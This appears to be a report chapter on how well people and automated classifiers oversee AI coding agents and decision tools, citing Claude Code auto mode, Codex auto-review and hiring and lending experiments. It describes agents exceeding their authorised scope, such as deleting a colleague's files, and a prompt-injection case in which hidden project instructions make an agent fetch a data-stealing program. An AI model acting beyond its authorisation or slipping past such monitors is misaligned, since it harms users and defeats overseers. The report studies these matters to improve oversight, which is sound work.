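Meta has not published how often its automated reviews miss a risk that a person would have caught. Anthropic has published such a comparison for Claude Code, its coding agent, which writes and runs software for developers. In the main experiment, people and an automated check reviewed the same dangerous commands, and people let most of them through. Anthropic sells Claude Code and wanted to remove most of its approval prompts, so it had an interest in this result. The gap between people and the automated check is large enough to be credible even to a fairly sceptical reader, but the experiment does not settle the broader question of whether people should oversee agents.

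### Prompts and approval fatigue

When a developer asks Claude Code to fix a program that fails its tests, the agent reads files, edits them and runs shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system, such as one to delete a folder. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent originally asked for approval before every file edit and shell command. A person therefore had to approve nearly every action that could do damage.

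A developer could face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, most of them for harmless commands. People pay less attention under these conditions, an effect called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts. Like the bank reviewer's 99% agreement rate, this figure proves little by itself.

By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows it to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

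Small studies outside Anthropic had similar findings. Only three of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a tool should not treat it as a sign of what the user wants.

Approval prompts can fail even when users pay attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt lacked information they needed. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so even a developer who reads the prompt carefully can't tell what it will do.

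Experienced users seem to adapt by moving from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes usage data from Anthropic in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users.

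### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, takes over most approvals. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, leaving out some exceptions.

| Proposed action | With prompts ("manual mode") | In auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project | Runs | Runs |
| Edit an ordinary file in the project | The developer decides | Runs |
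| Run a shell command that changes something | The developer decides | The classifier decides |
| Do something on the organisation's "ask" list | The developer decides | The developer decides |
| Do something on its "deny" list | Blocked | Blocked |

In auto mode, edits to project files skip the classifier because developers can inspect and undo them later with version control. The classifier checks most other actions at runtime.

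Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. A fast first stage leans towards blocking and flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions and reduces false alarms to 0.4%, measured on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both.

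The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might contain a persuasive excuse for a dangerous step. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the approval prompts return.

OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area and needed no approval. An automated reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. In four of the seven cases the agent found a safer route, so only three actions went to a person instead of 720.

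Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. By late November, according to its documentation, auto mode was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. One exception is organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Their sessions still start with approval prompts.

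### One dangerous command each

Before the change, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

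The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how often each caught what the other missed, so readers can calculate how many commands both stopped and how many neither stopped.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
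| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both, 943 dangerous commands would have been blocked instead of 937. Adding the person would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Catching those six extra commands would have required people to answer every prompt in every session. At an assumed 50 prompts per session, that is 52,650 prompts, or nearly 8,800 for each extra command caught.

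People refused six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or 5%. If their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16, in line with their overall rate of 13.6%. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. When two checks tend to fail on the same cases, the second adds less than its own detection rate suggests.

The combined figure assumes that testers would have behaved the same way with the classifier running. They might have been less careful if they knew software had already checked each command. But a person who saw only the three or four most doubtful commands of the day might have read them properly, and the experiment did not test that arrangement.

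People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but it may not account for the whole drop, because testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so careless people may be overrepresented among the late cases. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

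### How far the result reaches

The study probably understates how many dangerous commands developers catch at work, because the testers worked in a borrowed environment rather than on their own projects. A developer who knows that a folder holds three years of customer orders has a reason to stop at a command that deletes it, while a tester doesn't know what the folder holds and would lose nothing. On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

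The kind of danger matters more. The planted commands were clearly dangerous and of the kind the classifier was built to catch. It has more than 20 built-in rules against actions such as mass deletion and sending data outside the company. If an agent instead edits a shop's pricing code so that a discount applies twice, the classifier never examines the edit because it stays inside the project, and no single command looks alarming. A person could catch the mistake by reviewing the finished code, which is a different task from approving commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who review code carefully also look closely at the actions an agent asks to take.

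A study that measures how often a check catches problems also needs to report how often it raises false alarms, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic did not report a false alarm rate for the experiment. Its 0.4% rate comes from its own employees' ordinary work, and other workloads can produce much higher rates.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation does not keep people safe, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation. Willison is most worried about hidden instructions from attackers. For example, an attacker might add a step to a project's instructions that makes the agent download a helper program before running the tests, and that program might steal data. The command looks like any other installation, so a tired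 developer would probably approve it too.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found far more misses than Anthropic had reported. The paper attributes the difference to the different workload.

Whatever the exact rates, one advantage of the classifier is that a company can repair it once and distribute the repair to every user. Telling developers to read approval prompts more carefully is unlikely to work as well. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

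### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm included actions such as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

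Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects, but they are weaker evidence about the cause because users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Developers who kept the prompts may have done so because their work was riskier, in which case they would have had more serious accidents under either system.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may flag manual and automatic sessions at different rates. Anthropic gives only the percentages, but suppose, for illustration, that there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and that 1,000 manual and 3,000 automatic sessions were flagged. The published rates would then mean 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 automatic ones, so auto mode would have the worse record. Both published rates are also somewhat uncertain because the actual sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and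 a model graded them.

Finally, many users in manual mode had rules that let almost any program run without a prompt. Auto mode sets those rules aside, so part of the difference between the modes may come from commands that nobody reviewed. The comparison is still a fair test of the two products, but it is poor evidence about human judgement. The experiment supports the conclusion about judgement much better, because every tester saw the dangerous command.

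### Steps and plans

Claude Code also has a mode in which the agent first studies the project and writes a plan. The agent normally can't edit anything until the developer approves the plan. The developer can accept the plan, edit it or say what should change. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts for single actions.

The same developers who approve individual commands with little scrutiny evidently do engage when they review a plan for the whole task. A plan comes once, when the developer has to think about the task anyway, and it is written in the terms the developer knows best. Skill at spotting dangerous commands is not enough to decide whether to replace the login system or repair the old one, because that depends on what the developer wants.

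The contrast between plans and commands is a reason to look for human judgement at the level of goals and limits, but the 39% doesn't show that people are good at finding dangers in plans. A developer may reject a plan because it is too ambitious or uses the wrong library, and agents may produce more bad plans than bad commands. To measure how well people spot dangers, researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan and count how many people notice it, as Anthropic did with commands.

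### Saying what the agent may touch

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a stronger reason in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks whose instructions left unclear what the agent was allowed to do. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files too, and the automated check approves.

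Across the three products, the checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far and blocked 10% to 37% of legitimate ones. Stronger models did not reliably help. Codex's check missed 77 of 84 such actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. This happened because, in 132 of 143 cases, the rule that the action broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

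Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the agent's limits, for example that it may delete only Alex's files in the development area that belong to a particular component. On the same recorded actions, misses fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms also fell. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an action outside them in 384 runs. A person contributes far more by writing that sentence at the start than by inspecting every deletion. But the researchers took their sentences from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, while people writing their own would leave things out.

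Users may also avoid deciding. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action and blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. A second group decided only the cases that a model passed to them and blocked 53.9%. A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked about 40%.

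The third group did worse mostly because its rules decided so little in advance. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. The second group's result is just as much a problem for designs that depend on escalation, because people approved 46% of the excessive actions even though the model referred all seven to them every time.

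People did much better here than in Anthropic's experiment, perhaps because they saw at most 18 prompts, in plain language, about familiar matters. Their errors could also be much less serious than approving the destruction of a database. For example, nearly everyone allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Still, the study shows that moving people to setting rules helps only if they make the rules decisive.

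### What carries over to compliance work

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This is compatible with the 13.6% detection rate, because the experiment measured people answering a stream of mostly harmless prompts, while the advice concerns a few important changes that an engineer has time to examine. In its earlier account of auto mode, Anthropic conceded that the classifier may be worse for someone who carefully checks every action, though nobody has measured how much such a person catches.

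The retailer's privacy officer, who has ten minutes for each of 20 escalated files a day, is in a position closer to that engineer's than to the testers'. If the retailer instead asked the officer to click "release" on all 1,000 files, it would recreate the conditions in which people missed most of the danger. Planting errors, as AESIA recommends, would reveal the problem quickly, as the swapped prompt did.

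Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that an organisation can keep an "ask" list of actions that always need a person's approval and a "deny" list of actions the agent may never take, and that the classifier cannot override either list. A retailer could put transfers of health data on the "ask" list and transfers to couriers without a contract on the "deny" list, and leave routine delivery files to the classifier. A limit that a user states only in conversation is less secure, because the software may later drop that message to save space.

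The classifier, however, mainly checks whether the user wanted the action, and a specific request from the user lifts most of its blocks. A compliance agent has to stop some actions precisely because an employee asked for them, so most compliance rules would have to work like auto mode's few unconditional bans, which no request can lift.

Low impact is a weak justification for poorly authorised actions in compliance work too. In one of the runs with explicit limits, Yang and colleagues found that Codex's check had rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them anyway, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. A developer might accept those approvals, but the GDPR does not permit sending a customer's address to the wrong company just because the incident is small.

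The largest difference is that a command that wipes a database looks dangerous to anyone who understands it, whereas an unjustified rejection letter looks exactly like a justified one. An automated check that catches 89% of clearly dangerous commands may do much worse on letters, and so may a person who reads only the letter. A company that wants to replace human approvals in hiring or lending therefore needs to run its own test, with planted examples of the errors it fears, before it relies on Anthropic's numbers. Where the law requires a person to take part, as the anti-money-laundering regulation does for opening an account, a good test result would justify redesigning the person's task but not removing it.

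## Experiments on how well people oversee AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested how well professionals oversee AI advice on hiring and lending. Errors in such advice are harder to recognise than the dangerous commands shown to Anthropic's 1,053 testers.

### Hiring and lending with biased advice

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany, because they wanted real applicants whose performance they knew. Each person added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. They also decided how much of a 100-point loan they would repay after it had grown to 300 points. The researchers used these results to train two AI systems for hiring and two for lending. In each pair, the "fair" system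 did not use gender or nationality, while the other used both and strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. The professionals earned more if they picked people who added well or repaid generously. 460 worked without AI, 474 saw grades from a fair system and 477 saw grades from a discriminatory one. The researchers told the group using the discriminatory system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, and everyone was free to ignore the advice.

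The professionals followed the discriminatory systems as readily as the fair ones, so they did not correct the bias and became less likely to choose Italians. The gender result is more complicated because professionals working alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with a fair system and, according to the conference paper, turned into discrimination against women with a discriminatory one. The centre's full report, JRC (2025), instead describes an overall reduction in the bias against men, with a reversal among male professionals. An auditor looking only at the averages might have counted that reduction as progress, though it came from two opposite biases.

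Yet even when one applicant's grade was two levels higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore diagnose "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, rather than automation bias. This reluctance cost the professionals money. Lenders with the discriminatory system chose borrowers who repaid 110 points on average, while the borrowers it recommended would have repaid 120. The real gap may be smaller, since the team built the systems from the same 528 people and did not test them on anyone else. Professionals working alone did no better than chance.

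The paper also concludes that professionals overrode the fair systems to suit their own preferences, but its data only partly support this. Those who had said they preferred German applicants did choose more Germans. However, the link between stated preference and choice was about equally strong whether they had a fair system, a discriminatory one or none, so they seem to have applied their preferences to every decision rather than using the advice selectively.

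Choosing someone to add up numbers, with a few euros at stake, is not much like real hiring. But the follow-up interviews with 13 participants suggest causes that would also be present at work. Participants saw themselves as representing their employer and seemed unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

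Employers can rarely tell reviewers whether their hiring decisions were right, because they never see the work of the people they reject. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this makes automation bias hard to establish. Showing that an AI system unduly influenced a reviewer requires knowing what the right decision was, and the standard for a fair decision can change.

### Checking the work of agents

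Researchers have a clearer standard in programming, since they can know whether a piece of code is faulty. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six small tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a "silent defect" that the tests did not detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

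Participants fixed the silent defect in 28% of tasks in the first round and 51% in the second. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did more than run the compulsory tests. But they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40, produced evidence of the defect in 35 and understood that evidence in 30. They fixed 26 of those 30 defects, and two others by different routes. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero.

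Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. In the second round, they checked about as often as before but more often understood what they found. The improvement may be due to the feedback, to practice, or to both.

Better displays may help less than one would hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology firm judge answers from an agent that searches the web. For half the answers, they saw the ordinary record of the agent's steps. For the other half, they also saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the checklist. The published averages make it possible to work out the numbers behind those percentages:

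| | Ordinary record | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (hits) | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted (misses) | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected (false alarms) | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

People caught no more errors with the checklist. The whole gain came from two fewer false alarms, which could easily be chance. The checklist made people more confident, most of all when they accepted a wrong answer, where their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The green ticks may have reassured them, and some ticks were wrong because they repeated the agent's mistaken account.

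Oversight has worked better when something gave the reviewer a reason to doubt the output. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily recognised faulty code when a test failed. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, presumably because they had information about the families that the software lacked. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared parole decisions that people made alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus an explanation of its fairness. It found that the explanations helped. A warning alone seems not to be enough, since the JRC's participants also knew that their AI was biased.

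These results may not transfer well to ordinary work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) object in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, and that much of the remaining literature is conceptual.

### The ability to see a fault and the readiness to object

A reviewer can miss a fault because nothing looked wrong, or because something looked slightly odd but not odd enough to report. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to human oversight.

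The theory treats each case as giving the reviewer some degree of suspicion. Faulty cases arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart they are for a particular reviewer. The criterion, c, measures how suspicious a case must be before the reviewer objects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where H is the share of faulty cases the reviewer catches and F the share of sound cases the reviewer wrongly flags:

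d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A negative c means that the reviewer objects readily. Suppose three reviewers each read 100 faulty and 100 sound rejection letters (the figures are invented):

| | Anna | Boris | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 69 | 84 | 84 |
| Misses | 31 | 16 | 16 |
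| False alarms | 31 | 50 | 16 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Boris catches as many faulty letters as Clara, but only by objecting to half of the sound ones. He is no better than Anna at telling faulty letters from sound ones. If Anna's manager told her to be stricter, her results would come to resemble his. To match Clara, she would need something that improves her sensitivity, such as training, more time or better information. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers can only detect cues that are accessible and arrive in time.

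An employer that counts only hits can't tell Boris from Clara, and overall accuracy can mislead too. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two AI interfaces can produce equally accurate decisions while shifting how much evidence people require, and finds that expertise does not prevent this. In the web-search study, the reviewers were reluctant to object. Across both displays, they rejected only two of 48 right answers but accepted 22 of 48 wrong ones.

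### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Clara's results look good when half the letters are faulty. If only 10 letters in 1,000 are faulty, at the same threshold she catches eight of them but also objects to about 158 sound letters, so only one objection in 20 is right. Her colleagues will soon tire of the mistaken objections, and she will probably start objecting less.

If all she wants is to be right as often as possible, she should. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives the best threshold for objecting. In words:

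β = (sound cases ÷ faulty cases) × (value of passing a sound case + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

Here β is how many times more likely the evidence must be in a faulty letter than in a sound one to justify an objection. If the stakes are equal, β is 1 when half the letters are faulty and 99 when 1% are. At a threshold of 99, Clara would catch only about one faulty letter in ten and wrongly flag about one sound letter in 2,000. A skilled and attentive reviewer can therefore miss about nine out of ten rare errors.

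The best threshold changes if a miss matters more than a false alarm. If wrongly rejecting an applicant is 99 times as bad as needlessly querying a letter, the threshold returns to 1. An employer that wants Clara to catch most errors has to tell her so and accept the false alarms. Paying her by the number of letters she clears gives her a reason to query fewer of them.

People may also check an AI system less carefully after a run of good work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had produced a visible failure. When a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect, they fixed one of 11. Only six people were in the second situation, so this evidence is merely suggestive. Still, it fits the expectation that as an AI system improves and makes fewer errors, reviewers will catch a smaller share of those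 that remain.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued, based on earlier evidence of this kind, that they require people to do something they mostly cannot do. He considered such policies worse than useless because the promise of a human check makes it acceptable for an agency to adopt an algorithm that the public might otherwise refuse. When the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

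Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification won approval. At present, the burden usually falls on critics to show, after a system is running, that oversight has failed.

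Walter (2023), a policy brief on the AI Act from the German research institute ZEW, makes the narrower proposal of testing human oversight and not relying on it where the tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes matters worse. This would be easier to add to existing law, and it could apply to private employers, who have no democratic forum where they could seek approval.

Green is most convincing when the fault lies in the system's basic rule, as it did in Robodebt, because reviewing single cases does not correct the rule. But his alternative, approval in advance, also depends on people noticing faults and receiving full information, which Australia's Cabinet lacked when it considered Robodebt. The experiments show that oversight often fails as organisations now arrange it, but they do not show that every arrangement would fail.

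### Whether overseeing agents erodes skill

Even oversight that works at first may get worse. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", starting from an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise, and the less prepared they are for the rare moment when they have to take over. Their argument is roughly that people who delegate work to an AI agent stop doing the reasoning that the work used to require. They also lose track of what the agent is doing, because they watch its steps instead of choosing them. Eventually they judge the result by superficial signs, such as fluent writing or a plausible plan.

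Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents, which can create a feedback loop. If tired overseers approve any output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward agents for producing more of it, making careful review even harder.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is plausible, but Dissanayake's participants improved within a single session after they saw their results, so people can adapt somewhat when they learn about their mistakes.

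Another objection is that better explanations and tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that people need judgement to use an explanation, that explanations can create misplaced trust, and that no display removes the fatigue of a long session. The web-search study supports this reply, because its improved display made people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

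The most ambitious objection is that well-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated the necessary advances, but that answer could soon be out of date. Their better reply is that training on human preferences cannot replace oversight if the people giving the feedback have stopped paying attention. Someone would have to check their approvals against an independent measure of quality.

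The claim about lost skill is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. Much of the research cited for it concerns people who use AI, for example to write essays, rather than people who oversee agents for months. One of Dissanayake's interviewees said "my coding skills are getting rusty", but self-reports can't show how much an overseer's catch rate falls. To measure that, researchers would have to test the same overseers repeatedly over a long period.

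### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies, most of which have only indirect support.

One remedy is for the reviewer to record a decision before seeing the AI's answer, so that the answer cannot anchor it. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people think before they rely on AI can reduce over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike such systems. The reviewer also has to work through every case from scratch. The JRC's results suggest a further limit, because its professionals chose no better than chance when they worked alone, and they had their own biases. This remedy protects decisions from the AI's mistakes but not from the reviewer's, although comparing the two answers afterwards may reveal both.

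**Rotation** moves people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, before their attention fades. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but the study did not test whether changing tasks would have restored their attention. Rotating people too widely could leave cases with reviewers who don't know the subject.

Someone who benefits from an approval should not give it. Mitchell and colleagues base their advice on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) and add that the overseer must be competent, want to do the job well and gain from doing so. Participants in the JRC interviews put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, which shows why this separation matters. The interviews also suggest that moving the review to another department may not be enough, because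 its staff still work for the same company. None of these experiments compared independent reviewers with reviewers who stood to benefit.

**Practice without AI.** Reviewers regularly do the underlying work themselves. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results support choosing reviewers who can do the work, but they don't show that regular practice preserves skill. The study also included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

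The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) suggests giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. The improvement between Dissanayake's two rounds is encouraging. But The Parliament Magazine describes another experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

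Companies may be tempted to monitor reviewers' behaviour instead. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, but they warn that this is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure. Dissanayake's participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not, no doubt partly because repairs take time. When they fixed it, they also spent more of their time not typing. A company that judged reviewers by clicks and keystrokes might therefore penalise those who stop to think.

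### What 100 planted errors can measure

Organizations can directly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch by planting known errors among real cases, provided that no planted case can take effect. The separate test environment that AESIA recommends is safer, but reviewers may be more alert there than in their normal work.

Live planting may also help by making faulty cases less rare. If 1% of real letters are faulty and the employer adds five planted faulty letters to every 100, nearly 6% of the letters Clara sees will be faulty. If she adjusted her threshold to this mix, she would catch about a third of the faulty letters instead of a tenth, and would raise around eight false alarms per 1,000 sound letters. This assumes that the planted errors resemble the real ones and that she cannot tell which letters are planted.

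With 100 planted errors, the result is still fairly imprecise. If p is the share the reviewer catches and n the number of planted errors, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

For a reviewer who catches 80 of 100, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction. The ranges below use the Wilson method, which also works for rates near 0% and 100%.

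| Planted errors caught | Plausible range for the true catch rate |
|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40–60% |
| 80 of 100 | 71–87% |
| 95 of 100 | 89–98% |
| 100 of 100 | 96–100% |

One hundred planted errors are enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches half from one who catches nearly all, but too few to rank two reviewers who catch 70 and 80, since a gap of that size could be chance. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many planted errors.

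Collecting 100 results also takes time. If the retailer's privacy officer received one planted file a day, the test would last 100 working days, and the officer's attention might change in the meantime. Ten officers could produce 100 results in ten days, but these would measure the team's performance and reveal little about each officer. An officer who caught eight of ten errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. Dividing 100 errors among five kinds causes a similar problem, because catching 16 of 20 errors of one kind is compatible with a true rate between 58% and 92%.

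The ranges account only for chance, and the choice of planted errors can matter more. Dissanayake's participants fixed the silent defect in 75% of attempts at the refund task but in only 8% of attempts at the hardest one. A company that planted only errors like the missing refund would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors, however many it planted. Drawing the planted errors from past complaints and successful appeals would make them more realistic, but would leave out kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet. Independent experts would have to look for those by re-examining a random sample of the cases that reviewers approved.

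## Dividing a hiring compliance workflow between agents and people

An employer that knows what share of errors its reviewers catch can work out how many reviewers it needs and which cases they should see. Suppose a large employer receives 20,000 job applications a day. A high-risk AI tool reads each application and marks it "invite" or "reject", and a separate compliance agent checks the result before it takes effect. A result is faulty if it breaks the employer's hiring rules, for example because the tool counted a career break against someone. (All figures about this employer are invented.)

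### The workload

A reviewer needs six minutes to check a result properly and can do this work attentively for about five hours a day. The agent flags 3% of results, including 160 of the 200 that are faulty on an average day. Reviewers catch 70% of the faulty results they see.

| | Review everything | Review what the agent flags |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 20,000 | 600 |
| Time needed | 2,000 hours | 60 hours |
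| Reviewers | 400 | 12 |
| Faulty results among the cases | 200 | 160 |
| Faulty results corrected | 140 | 112 |

Reviewing only the flagged cases takes about half an hour per correction. Each day, reviewing everything would correct 28 more faulty results but take another 1,940 hours, or 69 hours for each extra correction.

Even the figure of 28 is optimistic, because reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, and only 1% of all results are faulty, compared with 27% of the flagged ones. If the 400 reviewers caught less than 56% of the faults, they would correct fewer than the 12 reviewers do.

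With 12 reviewers, 88 faulty results still take effect every day, or 22,000 over 250 working days. The agent missed 40 of the 88, and reviewers saw and passed the other 48. If the employer can afford more reviewers, it should probably have a second person recheck the flagged cases before it extends review to the unflagged ones. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, suggests such a double check for automatic processes that greatly affect people's rights. Rechecking the roughly 490 flagged results that the first reviewers leave unchanged each day would take 49 hours. If the second reviewers also caught 70% of the 48 remaining faults in those results, they would correct 34 more, with about an hour and a half of review per correction. They would actually correct fewer, because some faults are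 hard for anyone to see.

### Checking results that the agent did not flag

The 12 reviewers never see the 40 faulty results that the agent misses. To find out about these, the employer has people check a random 200 of the 19,400 unflagged results each day, which takes 20 hours and four more reviewers. The average number of faults in the sample is

200 × 40 ÷ 19,400 ≈ 0.41,

or one about every two and a half days. If reviewers overlook 30% of the faults here too, they find one every three and a half days. Either way, the sample repairs only about 1% of the agent's misses.

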